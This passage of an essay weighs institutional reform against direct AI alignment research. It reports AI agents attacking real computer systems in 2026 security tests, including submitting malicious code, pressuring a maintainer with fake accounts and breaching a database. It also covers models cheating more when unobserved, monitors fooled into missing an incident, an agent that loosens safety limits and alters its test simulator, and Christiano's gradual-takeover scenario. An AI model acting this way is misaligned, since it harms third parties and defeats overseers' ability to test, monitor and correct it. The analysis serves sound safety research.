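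Putting the results into practice took longer than the trial. The regulator's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but it took effect only in 2015 because the court that had created the audit system had to agree to the changes. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without re-checks, for example, a factory could still bribe the auditor assigned to it. Yet according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which funded the study, Gujarat had adopted random assignment and fixed fees but still not the on-site re-checks. Officials gave no reason, though the brief suggests a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The state-wide version may therefore not cut false reports by 80 per cent.

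Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on versions of the scheme but kept their existing rules, which asked factories only to certify their own compliance. Neither state had a court order or an established group of auditors to build on. In August 2025, sixteen years after the trial began, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that require random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also mention audits that companies themselves assign, so it is unclear how widely the requirement will apply. The National Productivity Council was given the job of running the national scheme in March 2026 and afterwards was still promising application forms for auditors "soon".

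The comparison group shows that the treated plants would not have improved as much on their own, but not whether Gujarat would have reformed its audits without a trial. It takes no economic theory to see that a factory should not pick its own auditor. Factories, auditors and officials had agreed for years that the system did not work, but they had not changed it. 3ie credits the trial with persuading the regulator's board, and the working relationship led to other reforms. J-PAL reports that in a later trial in Surat, factories that could trade permits for particle emissions cut those emissions by 20 to 30 per cent compared with factories under ordinary regulation.

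### Cheating on tests and waiting times

Some reforms have strengthened incentives without a reliable check on the results being measured. In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if too few pupils reached national norms, and to hold back pupils who failed the tests. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for teachers who had changed their pupils' answers. They searched for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and in which many pupils had given the same unusual run of answers. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and that its frequency changed strongly in response to fairly small changes in incentives.

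The school district then let them test their method. In 2002 it re-tested about 120 classes under supervision. Scores in the classes they suspected dropped by more than a full year of schooling on average, while scores in classes with good teachers held up. The district had quickly put the research to good use, but other districts did not routinely do the same. In 2011 state investigators reported cheating at 44 schools in Atlanta and implicated 178 teachers and principals.

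There was another reason besides cheating to doubt Chicago's rising scores. Jacob found in 2005 that scores on the high-stakes tests had risen sharply compared with earlier trends and other cities, but younger pupils did no better on a separate state exam that carried no penalties. They had presumably learned something about the high-stakes test that did not help them much with the subject.

England's health service is a more mixed example. From 2001 the government gave hospitals and ambulance services public star ratings based on targets, and managers of services with poor ratings could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in 2004. But some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside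 until staff were confident they could meet the target, because the clock started only when the patient came in.

Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under the limit. At one eye hospital, managers met a target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result.

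Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which enforced its targets less harshly, and found that the English regime did shorten waits for planned treatment. Still, the government could not know how many of the reported improvements were real. Bevan and Hood recommended better auditing and less predictable measurement, and the unannounced re-checks in Gujarat are an example of both.

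In these cases, researchers gave early warning. Campbell predicted the corruption of test scores twenty years before Chicago's reform. Governments could introduce a target immediately and claim credit when the figures improved, but an honest audit would cost money and might make the figures look worse.

### Social media feeds

Platforms that rank posts by how much attention they attract are a common example of a misaligned institution, and researchers can now test other ways of ranking posts without a platform's permission. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did so on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign and published the results in *Science* in 2025. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, then moved those posts up or down the user's feed.

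After ten days, users who saw fewer such posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale than users with an unaltered feed, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The researchers note that Americans' feelings towards the other party had taken roughly three years to change by that much. The effect is substantial for ten days, but the experiment does not establish whether it would last or change behaviour.

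A simpler reform would be to switch the ranking off. Germain Gauthier and colleagues tried this with almost 5,000 American users of X in a seven-week experiment in 2023, published in *Nature* in 2026. Moving people from a chronological feed to the platform's algorithm made them more active and shifted some of their political opinions to the right, but moving people the other way did not shift their opinions back. One reason may be that the algorithm had led users to follow new accounts, which they kept seeing in the chronological feed.

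Neither experiment has yet produced a benefit on the scale of kidney exchange. The researchers could change what volunteers saw, but only the platform's owner can change the default for everyone. If the default algorithm keeps people more active, the owner has a commercial reason not to change it, as Edelman and colleagues would predict.

### How soon, and for whom

Institutional work can do measurable good whether or not it helps with AI. Kidney exchange saves lives, New York now sends far fewer children to schools they didn't ask for, and a trial in Gujarat reduced factory pollution. But these are well-known successes, and reforms that quietly failed are less likely to have attracted careful study, so the average project probably does much less good.

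The benefits also take time. The quickest changes came in Boston and New York, where one authority ran admissions and its officials wanted a new system. Reforms that needed the cooperation of people who gained from the old arrangement took longer or lost important parts. In kidney exchange and pollution auditing, researchers identified useful improvements years before hospitals or regulators adopted them. A funder who wants benefits in the next few years would therefore probably do better to pay for adoption, including re-checking results, than for more theory.

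## The case for working directly on advanced AI

The case for spending alignment money on research on AI itself is that advanced AI puts more at stake, that its hardest problems will appear only in systems more capable than people, and that researchers can examine and change an AI system in ways that would be impossible with a company. Someone can make this case without disputing that kidney exchange saves lives or that better audits reduce pollution.

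Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems, gives mass loss of life and permanent loss of human control as examples of the catastrophes in question. A bad school-admissions rule can harm thousands of children, but a city can replace it, as Boston did. Nobody could reverse a permanent loss of control. This difference supports working directly on advanced AI only if the research can lower the risk.

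More capable AI could also create a new problem, because training normally relies on someone who can tell good outputs from bad ones. Anthropic gives the example of a student who takes tests from a less intelligent teacher. She may learn to write answers that the teacher will mark as correct, even when she knows they are wrong. Random grading mistakes would tend to average out, but a student can exploit mistakes she can predict. People who can't judge work themselves can often hire an expert who can, but this wouldn't be possible for work beyond every human expert.

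Researchers can start on this problem before advanced AI exists by using a weak model to oversee a stronger one. In 2023, for example, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4 with the much weaker GPT-2 as its overseer. A strong model trained this way might copy its overseer's mistakes or learn to do the task better than the overseer can, and researchers aim to make the second outcome more likely. Like the artificial marketplace of AI agents, such experiments give researchers less reason to test ideas on companies first. GPT-2 is an imperfect stand-in for a human overseer, but companies are imperfect test cases too, because shareholders oversee human managers rather than AI systems.

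### What a developer can do that a regulator cannot

In a forum reply, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said he was generally sceptical of the AI Objectives Institute's approach. Economic reforms have to treat people as black boxes and allow for whatever they might do. AI researchers do not face this restriction, so Shah thought they would handicap themselves by using methods that could also work in an economy. They could, for instance, inspect a model's weights closely enough to understand exactly what algorithm it runs, or make copies of the model to check whether it uses concepts consistently. Nobody can put a person in exactly the same situation twice, because the person remembers the first time.

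An AI researcher can return a model to the exact state it was in before a decision, change one sentence of what it has read, and run it again as often as the budget allows. The pollution trial in Gujarat, which tested how auditors responded to different incentives, required hundreds of factories and two years, and could yield only estimates of average effects.

Researchers can run tests on an AI model that no investigator could run on a human suspect. Anthropic did this in 2026 after its model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems during a security test. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Researchers re-ran it from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed pieces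 of the evidence to separate copies of the model, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system, which suggests that the original's reasoning was biased towards carrying on.

Inspecting the model's internal activity was less informative, giving only weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state or inconsistent with it. So of the advantages Shah listed, copying is well established, but researchers can still only hope to understand the weights fully.

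Copying also has a weakness, because a copy may recognise that it is being tested even though it has no memory of earlier tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent.

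In its safety audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how far to trust a good result. The engineers in Gujarat dealt with a similar problem by arriving unannounced. AI testers likewise need a test that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

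Shah found it more plausible that knowledge would transfer in the other direction, from AI alignment to improving capitalism, though he said he knew much less about that. If he is right, working directly on AI also has some value for institutions, and a comparison that includes only the benefits of institutional work for AI leaves that value out.

### How well the Federal Reserve behaves

A commenter in another forum discussion argued that today's institutions are far better aligned than AI systems with the same powers would be. The commenter compared the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, with an imaginary AI system that had taken over its job, because current chatbots have too little power for a fair comparison. People can give the Federal Reserve a goal such as maximum employment and stable prices, and it will pursue that goal within legal and ethical limits. It makes mistakes,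 but not on the scale of human extinction. The commenter thought people would consider AI alignment solved if an AI system could replace the Federal Reserve and behave equally well.

The commenter soon acknowledged misreading the post they were answering, but the argument does not depend on the misreading. It does depend on a guess about how a powerful AI system would behave. The Federal Reserve is also a much more favourable example than Purdue Pharma would be. Still, the comparison shows how much the stated goal leaves out. Officials fill the gaps because they have ordinary scruples, careers and legal duties, like the worker who walks around the vase in Hadfield's example, but giving an AI system the same goal would not give it those scruples.

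The commenter nevertheless thought that institutions might be harder to align than AI. Institutions are hard to inspect and copy, as Shah said of people, and they have nothing like a model's weights that can be adjusted gradually. Powerful institutions also already exist, so reformers have to change established organisations, whereas nobody has yet built the most powerful AI systems. The commenter noted that this last difference could also make AI harder to align, because people have less experience with it.

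An institution can behave better than an equally powerful AI system and still be harder to improve. A funder cares more about how hard each is to improve, and on this the commenter's list favours direct work. Another forum essay goes further, arguing that aligning AI is fundamentally easier than aligning people because developers control an AI system's design, training data and training. But the essay also warns that humanity would probably be doomed if it had only markets, governments and similar methods to align AI systems far more capable than people. One reader added that laws and contracts might not matter much to an agent that much more capable than people.

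### Why a company is a weak model of superintelligence

A superintelligent system would be more capable than people across virtually all domains. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, disputes some writers' claim that large companies already fit this description. It argues that companies greatly outperform individuals only on work that many people can share. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than choose its strongest player. Similarly, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team drawn from the rest of the world.

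Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, illustrates the limit with a simple model. In it, the quality of one person's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and a team always uses its best idea. The best idea then averages about 111 for two people, 150 for a hundred and 165 for a thousand. (His video gives lower figures, but these are correct for the curve he describes.) Even if everyone on Earth contributed, the best idea would average only about 230.

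Miles considers this too generous to companies, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and their managers have to recognise the best one. In 2016 the AI system AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a commentator first took for a mistake, but the move helped win the game. If an employee had suggested it, a company would probably have rejected it.

Companies are also slow to react. A thousand employees can add up a long list of numbers quickly by each taking a part, but they cannot speed up a calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before. So a company can do a lot of work but cannot react faster than the people in it, which Miles thinks is a large part of why governments can control companies. An AI system could both do more work than a company and react faster.

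The people inside a company also restrain it. Arbital points out that an executive may turn down a profitable plan for fear of prosecution, and that even a tobacco company's staff would object to being turned into paperclips. Companies rarely improve the way they think, and their rivals, governments and customers think as fast as they do. A superintelligent system might improve its own algorithms, run much faster than a human brain and work with perfectly cooperative copies of itself. The size of its lead would depend on how much each improvement helped it make further ones, which nobody knows.

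These differences do not refute the case for institutional work, which requires only that some lessons carry over, but they indicate which lessons might not. Many human safeguards work because different people have different interests and make different mistakes. Ten copies of one model may well overlook the same fault, which auditors from ten different firms are unlikely to do. Arbital also objects to arguing from the analogy that companies are "the real danger" without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or improbable. O'Reilly's account of Purdue Pharma shows that companies can do terrible damage, but it does not show that AI would do less.

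### A theorem about capable agents

Goodhart's law implies that harder optimisation of a proxy can make results worse, but not how much worse. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, the results become catastrophic once the agent is capable enough.

In the model, a designer's true preferences give every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. These preferences are too complex to write down, so the designer gives the agent a proxy that scores outcomes roughly the same way. The agent then learns about its environment and chooses the action with the highest expected proxy score. A fully capable agent knows exactly how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, and always finds the action with the highest expected score.

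Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if its average value falls below a threshold somewhere between two cases. In the first, a random, untrained network controls a robot, which falls over and lies on the floor. The robot is useless but does little harm, because it doesn't know enough about the world to do anything else. In the second, a superintelligent robot understands the world but maximises a random scoring rule. This is much more dangerous, because the robot would rearrange the world into whatever scored highest, and people would probably value little of the result.

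They then ask how much the proxy must reveal about the designer's preferences to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold. They measure this in bits, where one bit is the most that the answer to a yes-or-no question can provide. The theorem gives a minimum:

bits needed ≥ *D* ÷ *a*

Here *a* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome has the best chance. *D* is

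*D* = *t* log₂(*t*/*q*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *q*)),

where *t* is the threshold and *q* is slightly above the average value that comes from maximising a random rule. *D* grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

A special case in the paper shows where the formula comes from. Suppose each outcome is either safe, worth 1, or unsafe, worth 0, and one in a thousand is safe. An agent that acts at random still does no harm nine times in ten, because most simple actions lead to ordinary results. The agent will be able to reach only one outcome in a million, and the designer cannot know in advance which ones. The threshold is a 50% chance of a safe outcome.

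Imagine sorting the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy score in that group. Since it could be any group, the top scorer has to be safe in about half of them. If the proxy contained no information about safety, it would be safe in only one in a thousand. The formula puts the cost of the improvement at

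0.5 log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4 bits per group,

or about 4 million bits in all. If the designer supplies the information by comparing pairs of outcomes, each comparison provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons. Just to do as well as the agent that acts at random, the designer would need about 8.5 million.

Numbers like these would be manageable for a large company. Marklund and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion by considering an agent that maintains a company's software. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes of data, and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes in case most prove unattainable. But by their own analysis, the designer needs only enough information to pick out *some* safe outcome, not to describe one in full. If a vast number of detailed histories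 are equally safe, picking one could take far less than a terabyte. The theorem is sound, but the claim that a safe objective would need an impractical amount of information rests on this rough estimate.

In one of the paper's examples, an electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and for passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but it could not list every trick in advance.

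A less capable agent can do better with the same kind of proxy. If the agent is penalised for departing from random, harmless behaviour, it will shift only slightly towards actions that score well, and can gain something without reaching the strange outcomes where the proxy no longer matches the preferences it stands for. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer provides, some proxy and some strength of optimisation will beat acting at random, as long as some harmless actions are better than others. Developers already use similar limits when they keep a model close to its starting point or stop training early. The proof does not establish where to set the limit or how much developers will gain, and tightening the limit sacrifices more of what a capable system could achieve.

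This may explain why proxies often work well enough in institutions. Chicago's teachers and England's hospital managers had only human ability to look for loopholes. If the theorem describes real systems, experience with people would give little warning of what a far more capable agent might find.

### Which assumptions matter

The theorem applies to an objective the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues recognise that a designer could instead keep correcting the objective after seeing what the agent does, and that the agent could ask when it is unsure. In the electricity example, the agent might ask whether it may loosen the safety limits. The designer would then have to answer the questions that came up, rather than cover every possibility in advance. But this works only if the agent asks and accepts the answer, and if the designer understands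 what the agent proposes. Direct work on oversight tries to secure these conditions.

The objective also depends only on outcomes. A designer could instead judge actions, for instance by forbidding the agent to edit the simulator whatever the benefits, or by training it to imitate careful engineers. The theorem does not cover such rules. But much of the promise of superintelligence lies in rewarding results that nobody knows how to achieve, such as a cure for cancer, so developers have good reason to keep rewarding outcomes. They already do this when they score code by whether it passes its tests.

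The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but in practice someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes that all have the same value, and argue that the information needed could still be enormous. Their argument assumes that an agent can attain either every outcome in a cluster or none of them. If people could instead describe safe outcomes in broad categories, and a capable agent could nearly always reach at least one outcome in some category, *a* would be close to 1. The minimum would then fall to *D* alone, and the theorem would no longer rule out a short description of a safe objective.

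The paper's abstract states that the results apply to any objective that modern AI companies produce, but its conclusion qualifies this claim. Companies usually stop training at some point and release a model with fixed weights, which is not explicitly maximising anything. The paper leaves to future research whether such a model might behave as if it were. The theorem is therefore a good reason to study limits on capability and ways of correcting an AI system in use, but it does not show that catastrophe is the likely result of current methods.

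### Whether the danger is still speculative

In 2026, AI systems acted against their developers' wishes in ways that affected real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests whether new models could carry out cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* describes a challenge that it ran 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of 43 for Claude Mythos 5, so the behaviour was apparently much rarer in the other models. In the most serious case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The attempt caused no real-world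 harm.

Anthropic found four more incidents in its own security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the company was part of the exercise. A third model, used only for internal research, stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. This may have been luck, because it usually carried on in repeat runs.

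In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulated versions of the AISI incident to test whether the models had simply been confused about what was real. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

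All these tests were unusual, because the models had instructions to attack something and the testers had switched off safeguards that normally apply. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers a wider range of work and describes milder behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic judged the impact of these cases minimal. Serious incidents appear to be rare. When the company searched about 481 million transcripts from testing and training, it found no other incidents as severe as the four it already knew about.

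The incidents also do not show AI systems pursuing plans of their own. In Anthropic's four cases, the models recklessly kept trying to complete the task they had, and the company found no sign of other goals, cooperation between agents or attempts to escape oversight. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, however, did cooperate. Misaligned behaviour is no longer hypothetical, but critics can still say that nobody has observed a system that could permanently take control from people.

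It is also unclear whether greater capability will make the problem worse. In a simulated test based on these incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning, which may explain some of the improvement. This is evidence that direct work can produce results quickly. However, in the company's replica of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the result may not predict their behaviour in a real one. Anthropic had not found misalignment this severe when it tested the earlier models before release.

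Oversight may also become harder. One set of Anthropic's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment is not solved. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some of them faster than the researchers expected. If that continues, the next incident will be harder to learn from than these were, which is a reason to do some of the direct work now instead of waiting for more capable systems.

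## The case that law and competition will contain AI agents

The economist Robin Hanson thinks it is too early for most research on aligning advanced AI. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019), he argues that economists have long studied what people lose by delegating to agents and usually find that the losses are modest, so he sees no reason to expect a catastrophe from delegating to AI. Even if AI agents turned out to be unusually troublesome, he thinks it would be a mistake to start solving the problem so long before anyone knows the details, just as it would have been far too early to worry about cars or nuclear weapons in the year 1000.

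Hanson was answering a scenario by Paul Christiano, in which people lose control gradually while most things seem to be going well.

### Getting what we measure

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) notes that trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. Reducing reported crime is easier than reducing actual crime, and persuading someone is easier than helping them find out what is true. He argues that AI will widen this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies. Police forces might then reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies might raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. For a while, people would notice these problems and improve the measures. Eventually that job would become too complex for them, and they would hand it to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals of their own. People would get richer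 for some time, and might never agree that things had gone wrong.

In the second half of the scenario, some AI systems act to increase their own influence. Training could produce such systems by accident, since performing well in training is a good way to gain influence later. Testing for good behaviour might only select the systems that are best at appearing well behaved. These systems would remain useful until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack caused many automated systems to fail at once, and people could not regain control. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems, but finds it very plausible that it would by default. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he describes the most likely danger as a world in which very few people understand the most important domains.

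### Why Hanson expects modest losses

Hanson reads this as a claim about principal-agent problems. He finds it plausible that agents' rents and principals' losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If the project in the earlier bonus example were worth twice as much and took twice the effort, the agent's rent would double from 10 to 20, but the principal's gain would also double. Delegation would end in catastrophe only if the losses grew so much faster than the benefits that people ended up far worse off than before.

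Hanson knows of no support for this in the economics of agency. Economists usually assume that agents reason perfectly, yet the agents in their models still tend to earn limited rents. He imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to manage the kingdom. He argues that it is far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable managers, and he suspects the opposite. Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers on principals and agents when he wrote, so he puts the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different.

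Hanson also lists conditions that do make agency problems worse, including hidden actions, noisy information about results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate. Intelligence is not on the list, but some of these conditions already apply to AI. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, had coordinated with one another. An operator can easily replace one copy of a model with another, but the list still gives some reason to expect more trouble from AI agents than from human ones, even if the AI agents are no smarter.

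He expects law to provide much of the protection. He has compared living alongside far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they care most that the inhabitants respect their property. If robots kept the peace with people using the same laws they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on their investments, though no longer at the centre of events.

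### Richer but less influential

Christiano would count much of that comfortable retirement as a loss. He told Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), that his scenario does not require unusually large rents. Ordinary rents would give AI systems some wealth and influence of their own, and the main loss would come later, when the systems used them. Unless there were a conflict, people would still be richer than before, much as a rising China makes Americans richer, but they would have a smaller share of influence over the future.

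Some made-up figures show how both could be true. Suppose people start with wealth of 100, which grows by 3 per cent a year, and AI systems start with 1, which grows by 10 per cent because they save nearly everything. After 70 years the two are about equal. People are then almost eight times as rich as they were, but they own only half the total, and their share is falling.

To accumulate resources, AI systems need some way to keep what they gain. Hanson and Christiano agree that the ordinary income from an AI system's work could go to its owner, so only rents would make the system itself rich. Those rents could be money, spare computing power or influence over people. Carlier and Davidson note that a system would have difficulty keeping its gains if its operator switched it off after each task. Laws on what AI agents may own and how long they may run would therefore affect how much they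 could accumulate.

Christiano also answered the example of the child ruler. He argued that the trouble starts when the neighbouring king gets much smarter advisers. To keep up, the child has to defer more and more to his own advisers, until the competition between the kingdoms is too complex for him to understand. This is a good reply because the competition that Hanson counts on to make agents serve their principals well also gives principals a reason to hand over control they would rather keep. Hanson asked for a concrete model in which both rulers end up worse off.

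He also complained that Christiano had changed the subject to the old fear that machines will become richer than people. The original scenario described machines that manipulate people while appearing to help them. Carlier and Davidson thought this a reasonable reading. They also reported the researcher Ben Garfinkel's objection that people have used more proxies since the Industrial Revolution, and optimised them harder, while life has kept improving. That is evidence against the first half of Christiano's scenario, though it comes from a period in which people did all the optimising.

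### Advisers who took the throne

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (Armstrong, 2019), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong looked at what happened to real child rulers. Edward V of England was deposed, and probably killed, by his protector, who became Richard III. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents in places where strong institutions punish the worst behaviour. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on institutions or rivals being able to restrain powerful AI agents too, and Armstrong did not think anyone could count on that.

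One reader objected that a list of deposed child rulers does not show how common such betrayals were. If advisers deposed adult rulers just as often, a wide gap in ability between ruler and adviser would not seem to matter much. Hanson similarly replied that a few historical cases do not show that smarter agents cause bigger problems on average. He added that plenty of research on agency does not assume enforceable contracts.

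Another reader objected to looking at the average, because a single failure could be enough to cause a disaster. If each of 1,000 powerful AI systems had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, a typical system would be very safe, but the chance of at least one disaster would be 63 per cent. This seems to me the stronger objection to Hanson.

Carlier and Davidson were less worried about enforcement. They argued that people would quickly notice if AI systems could not be held to their agreements, and would stop using them. A reader objected that people might notice only after the systems had become too powerful to stop, might not want to give them up while growing richer, or might accept small losses while a larger risk built up. Events in 2026 fit the last of these doubts, since developers kept releasing more capable agents after earlier ones had broken into real computer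 systems.

### What the models leave out

Hanson said that some models pair a fallible principal with a perfectly rational agent and show no huge increase in rents. When a reader asked which models he meant, he linked to three papers, but the reader reported that none fit the description. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and consulted several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a company that exploits its customers' mistakes. A forum curator praised the review but noted that it does not explain how the search was done, which matters because its conclusion depends on a lack of such papers.

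A more serious gap is that most models assume the principal knows everything the agent could do. Such a principal can always decline to delegate, so she never expects to be worse off for delegating. The models therefore rule out catastrophic surprises. Carlier and Davidson illustrate this gap with an example from computer scientist Stuart Russell. Someone asks a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it invents a catalyst that works extremely fast but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

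The bonus example can include a surprise of this kind. Suppose the agent can also fake a success, at a cost of 2 to himself and 1,000 to the principal. A principal who knows this will change the contract, but one who doesn't will offer the usual bonus of 25. The agent will then fake a success and gain 23, compared with 10 for honest work. The principal's loss is so large only because the example assumes that a harmful action exists and that the principal has overlooked it. For this reason, Carlier and Davidson doubted that economists could learn much about AI accidents by adding unawareness to their models. The main uncertainty is whether an AI system will have such an action available, which a model of contracts cannot settle.

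Hanson disagreed in the discussion of Carlier and Davidson's review. He replied that real principals overlook things all the time, so economists would have good reason to model unawareness if it explained a large share of real agency failures. He added that simple models can be useful even when their conclusions follow directly from their assumptions, as with supply and demand. He thought that people worried about AI should either build such models or explain why unawareness of AI would be so different from the ordinary kind. He also denied having called the existing research strong evidence against catastrophe, and said his claim was only about who has the burden of argument.

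That narrower claim is fair, but it gives little reassurance, because research that assumes there will be no unforeseen actions cannot show that such actions would be harmless. Some of the modelling Hanson asked for now exists. The theorem by Marklund and colleagues describes conditions under which greater capability turns an imperfect objective into a catastrophe. The dispute can therefore focus on whether those conditions hold instead of who has to provide an argument.

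### Why competition may not remove rents

Wei Dai questioned the review's claim that agents will get some rents. Dai asked why many agents competing for a job wouldn't bid against one another until none of them gained anything from it. Dai also pointed to a lecture that presented a model in which interests conflict and monitoring is imperfect, but agents earn no rent. Carlier and Davidson changed the claim to say that AI agents could get some rents, but they still thought rents likely because competition is hardly ever perfect.

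The bonus example suggests that competition alone may not eliminate an AI agent's rent. Suppose a rival offers to do the job for a bonus of 20 instead of 25. The principal should refuse, because with that bonus the rival would gain 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6 by working and 0.4 × 20 = 8 by idling. Competition cannot push the bonus below 25 without removing the reason to work. Rivals with money could still compete the rent away by paying for the job in advance, but an AI agent that owns nothing cannot do this, so in this model its rent would survive even if a million identical copies competed for the job.

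All of this assumes that the agent wants the bonus. For an AI agent, that is far from certain.

### Paying, watching and punishing an AI agent

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) supports Hanson's view that economists already have many of the right tools. It argues that new terms for scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own goals, describe behaviour that the mechanism design literature had already defined. But the usual remedies may not work on AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt examines three of them and finds difficulties with each.

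The first is incentives. A company can tie a manager's pay to its profits because the manager wants money, but an AI agent may not. Developers might train an agent to value its own resources, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent. Kolt adds that many failures of AI agents come from a lack of competence. A bonus would not help a customer service agent give correct answers about an unfamiliar case.

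Monitoring human agents is already imperfect, since people often hire an agent precisely because they lack the skill to judge the work. AI agents can also act too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. Other AI systems could watch them, but these may have the same faults, and people who trust the monitors may become careless. Kolt sees one advantage over human agents, since developers can make AI agents record their actions automatically and can read their intermediate reasoning. That advantage has since weakened, given the evidence from the UK AI Security Institute that this reasoning is becoming less reliable for monitoring.

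Enforcement depends on being able to dismiss or punish an agent. Fines, prison and disgrace deter people who care about money, freedom and reputation. An AI agent trained to value its freedom might respond to the threat of losing it, but it would then also have a reason to resist being switched off. Even an agent that does not resist may be costly to stop if a business depends on it.

Kolt's objections apply mainly to rules aimed at the AI agent itself. Companies that build and use agents do care about fines and lost customers, and liability is one of his three principles for governing agents. This leaves a narrower version of the third position, in which law and competition discipline companies, and companies control their agents. This version has the same weakness as Törnberg's proposal to hold operators responsible, because companies can control their agents only if direct work has produced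 methods for doing so.

### How prices restrain AI agents

Competition might also restrain AI agents without any court or regulator. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies this possibility in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026). He uses a general equilibrium model, in which wages and prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market.

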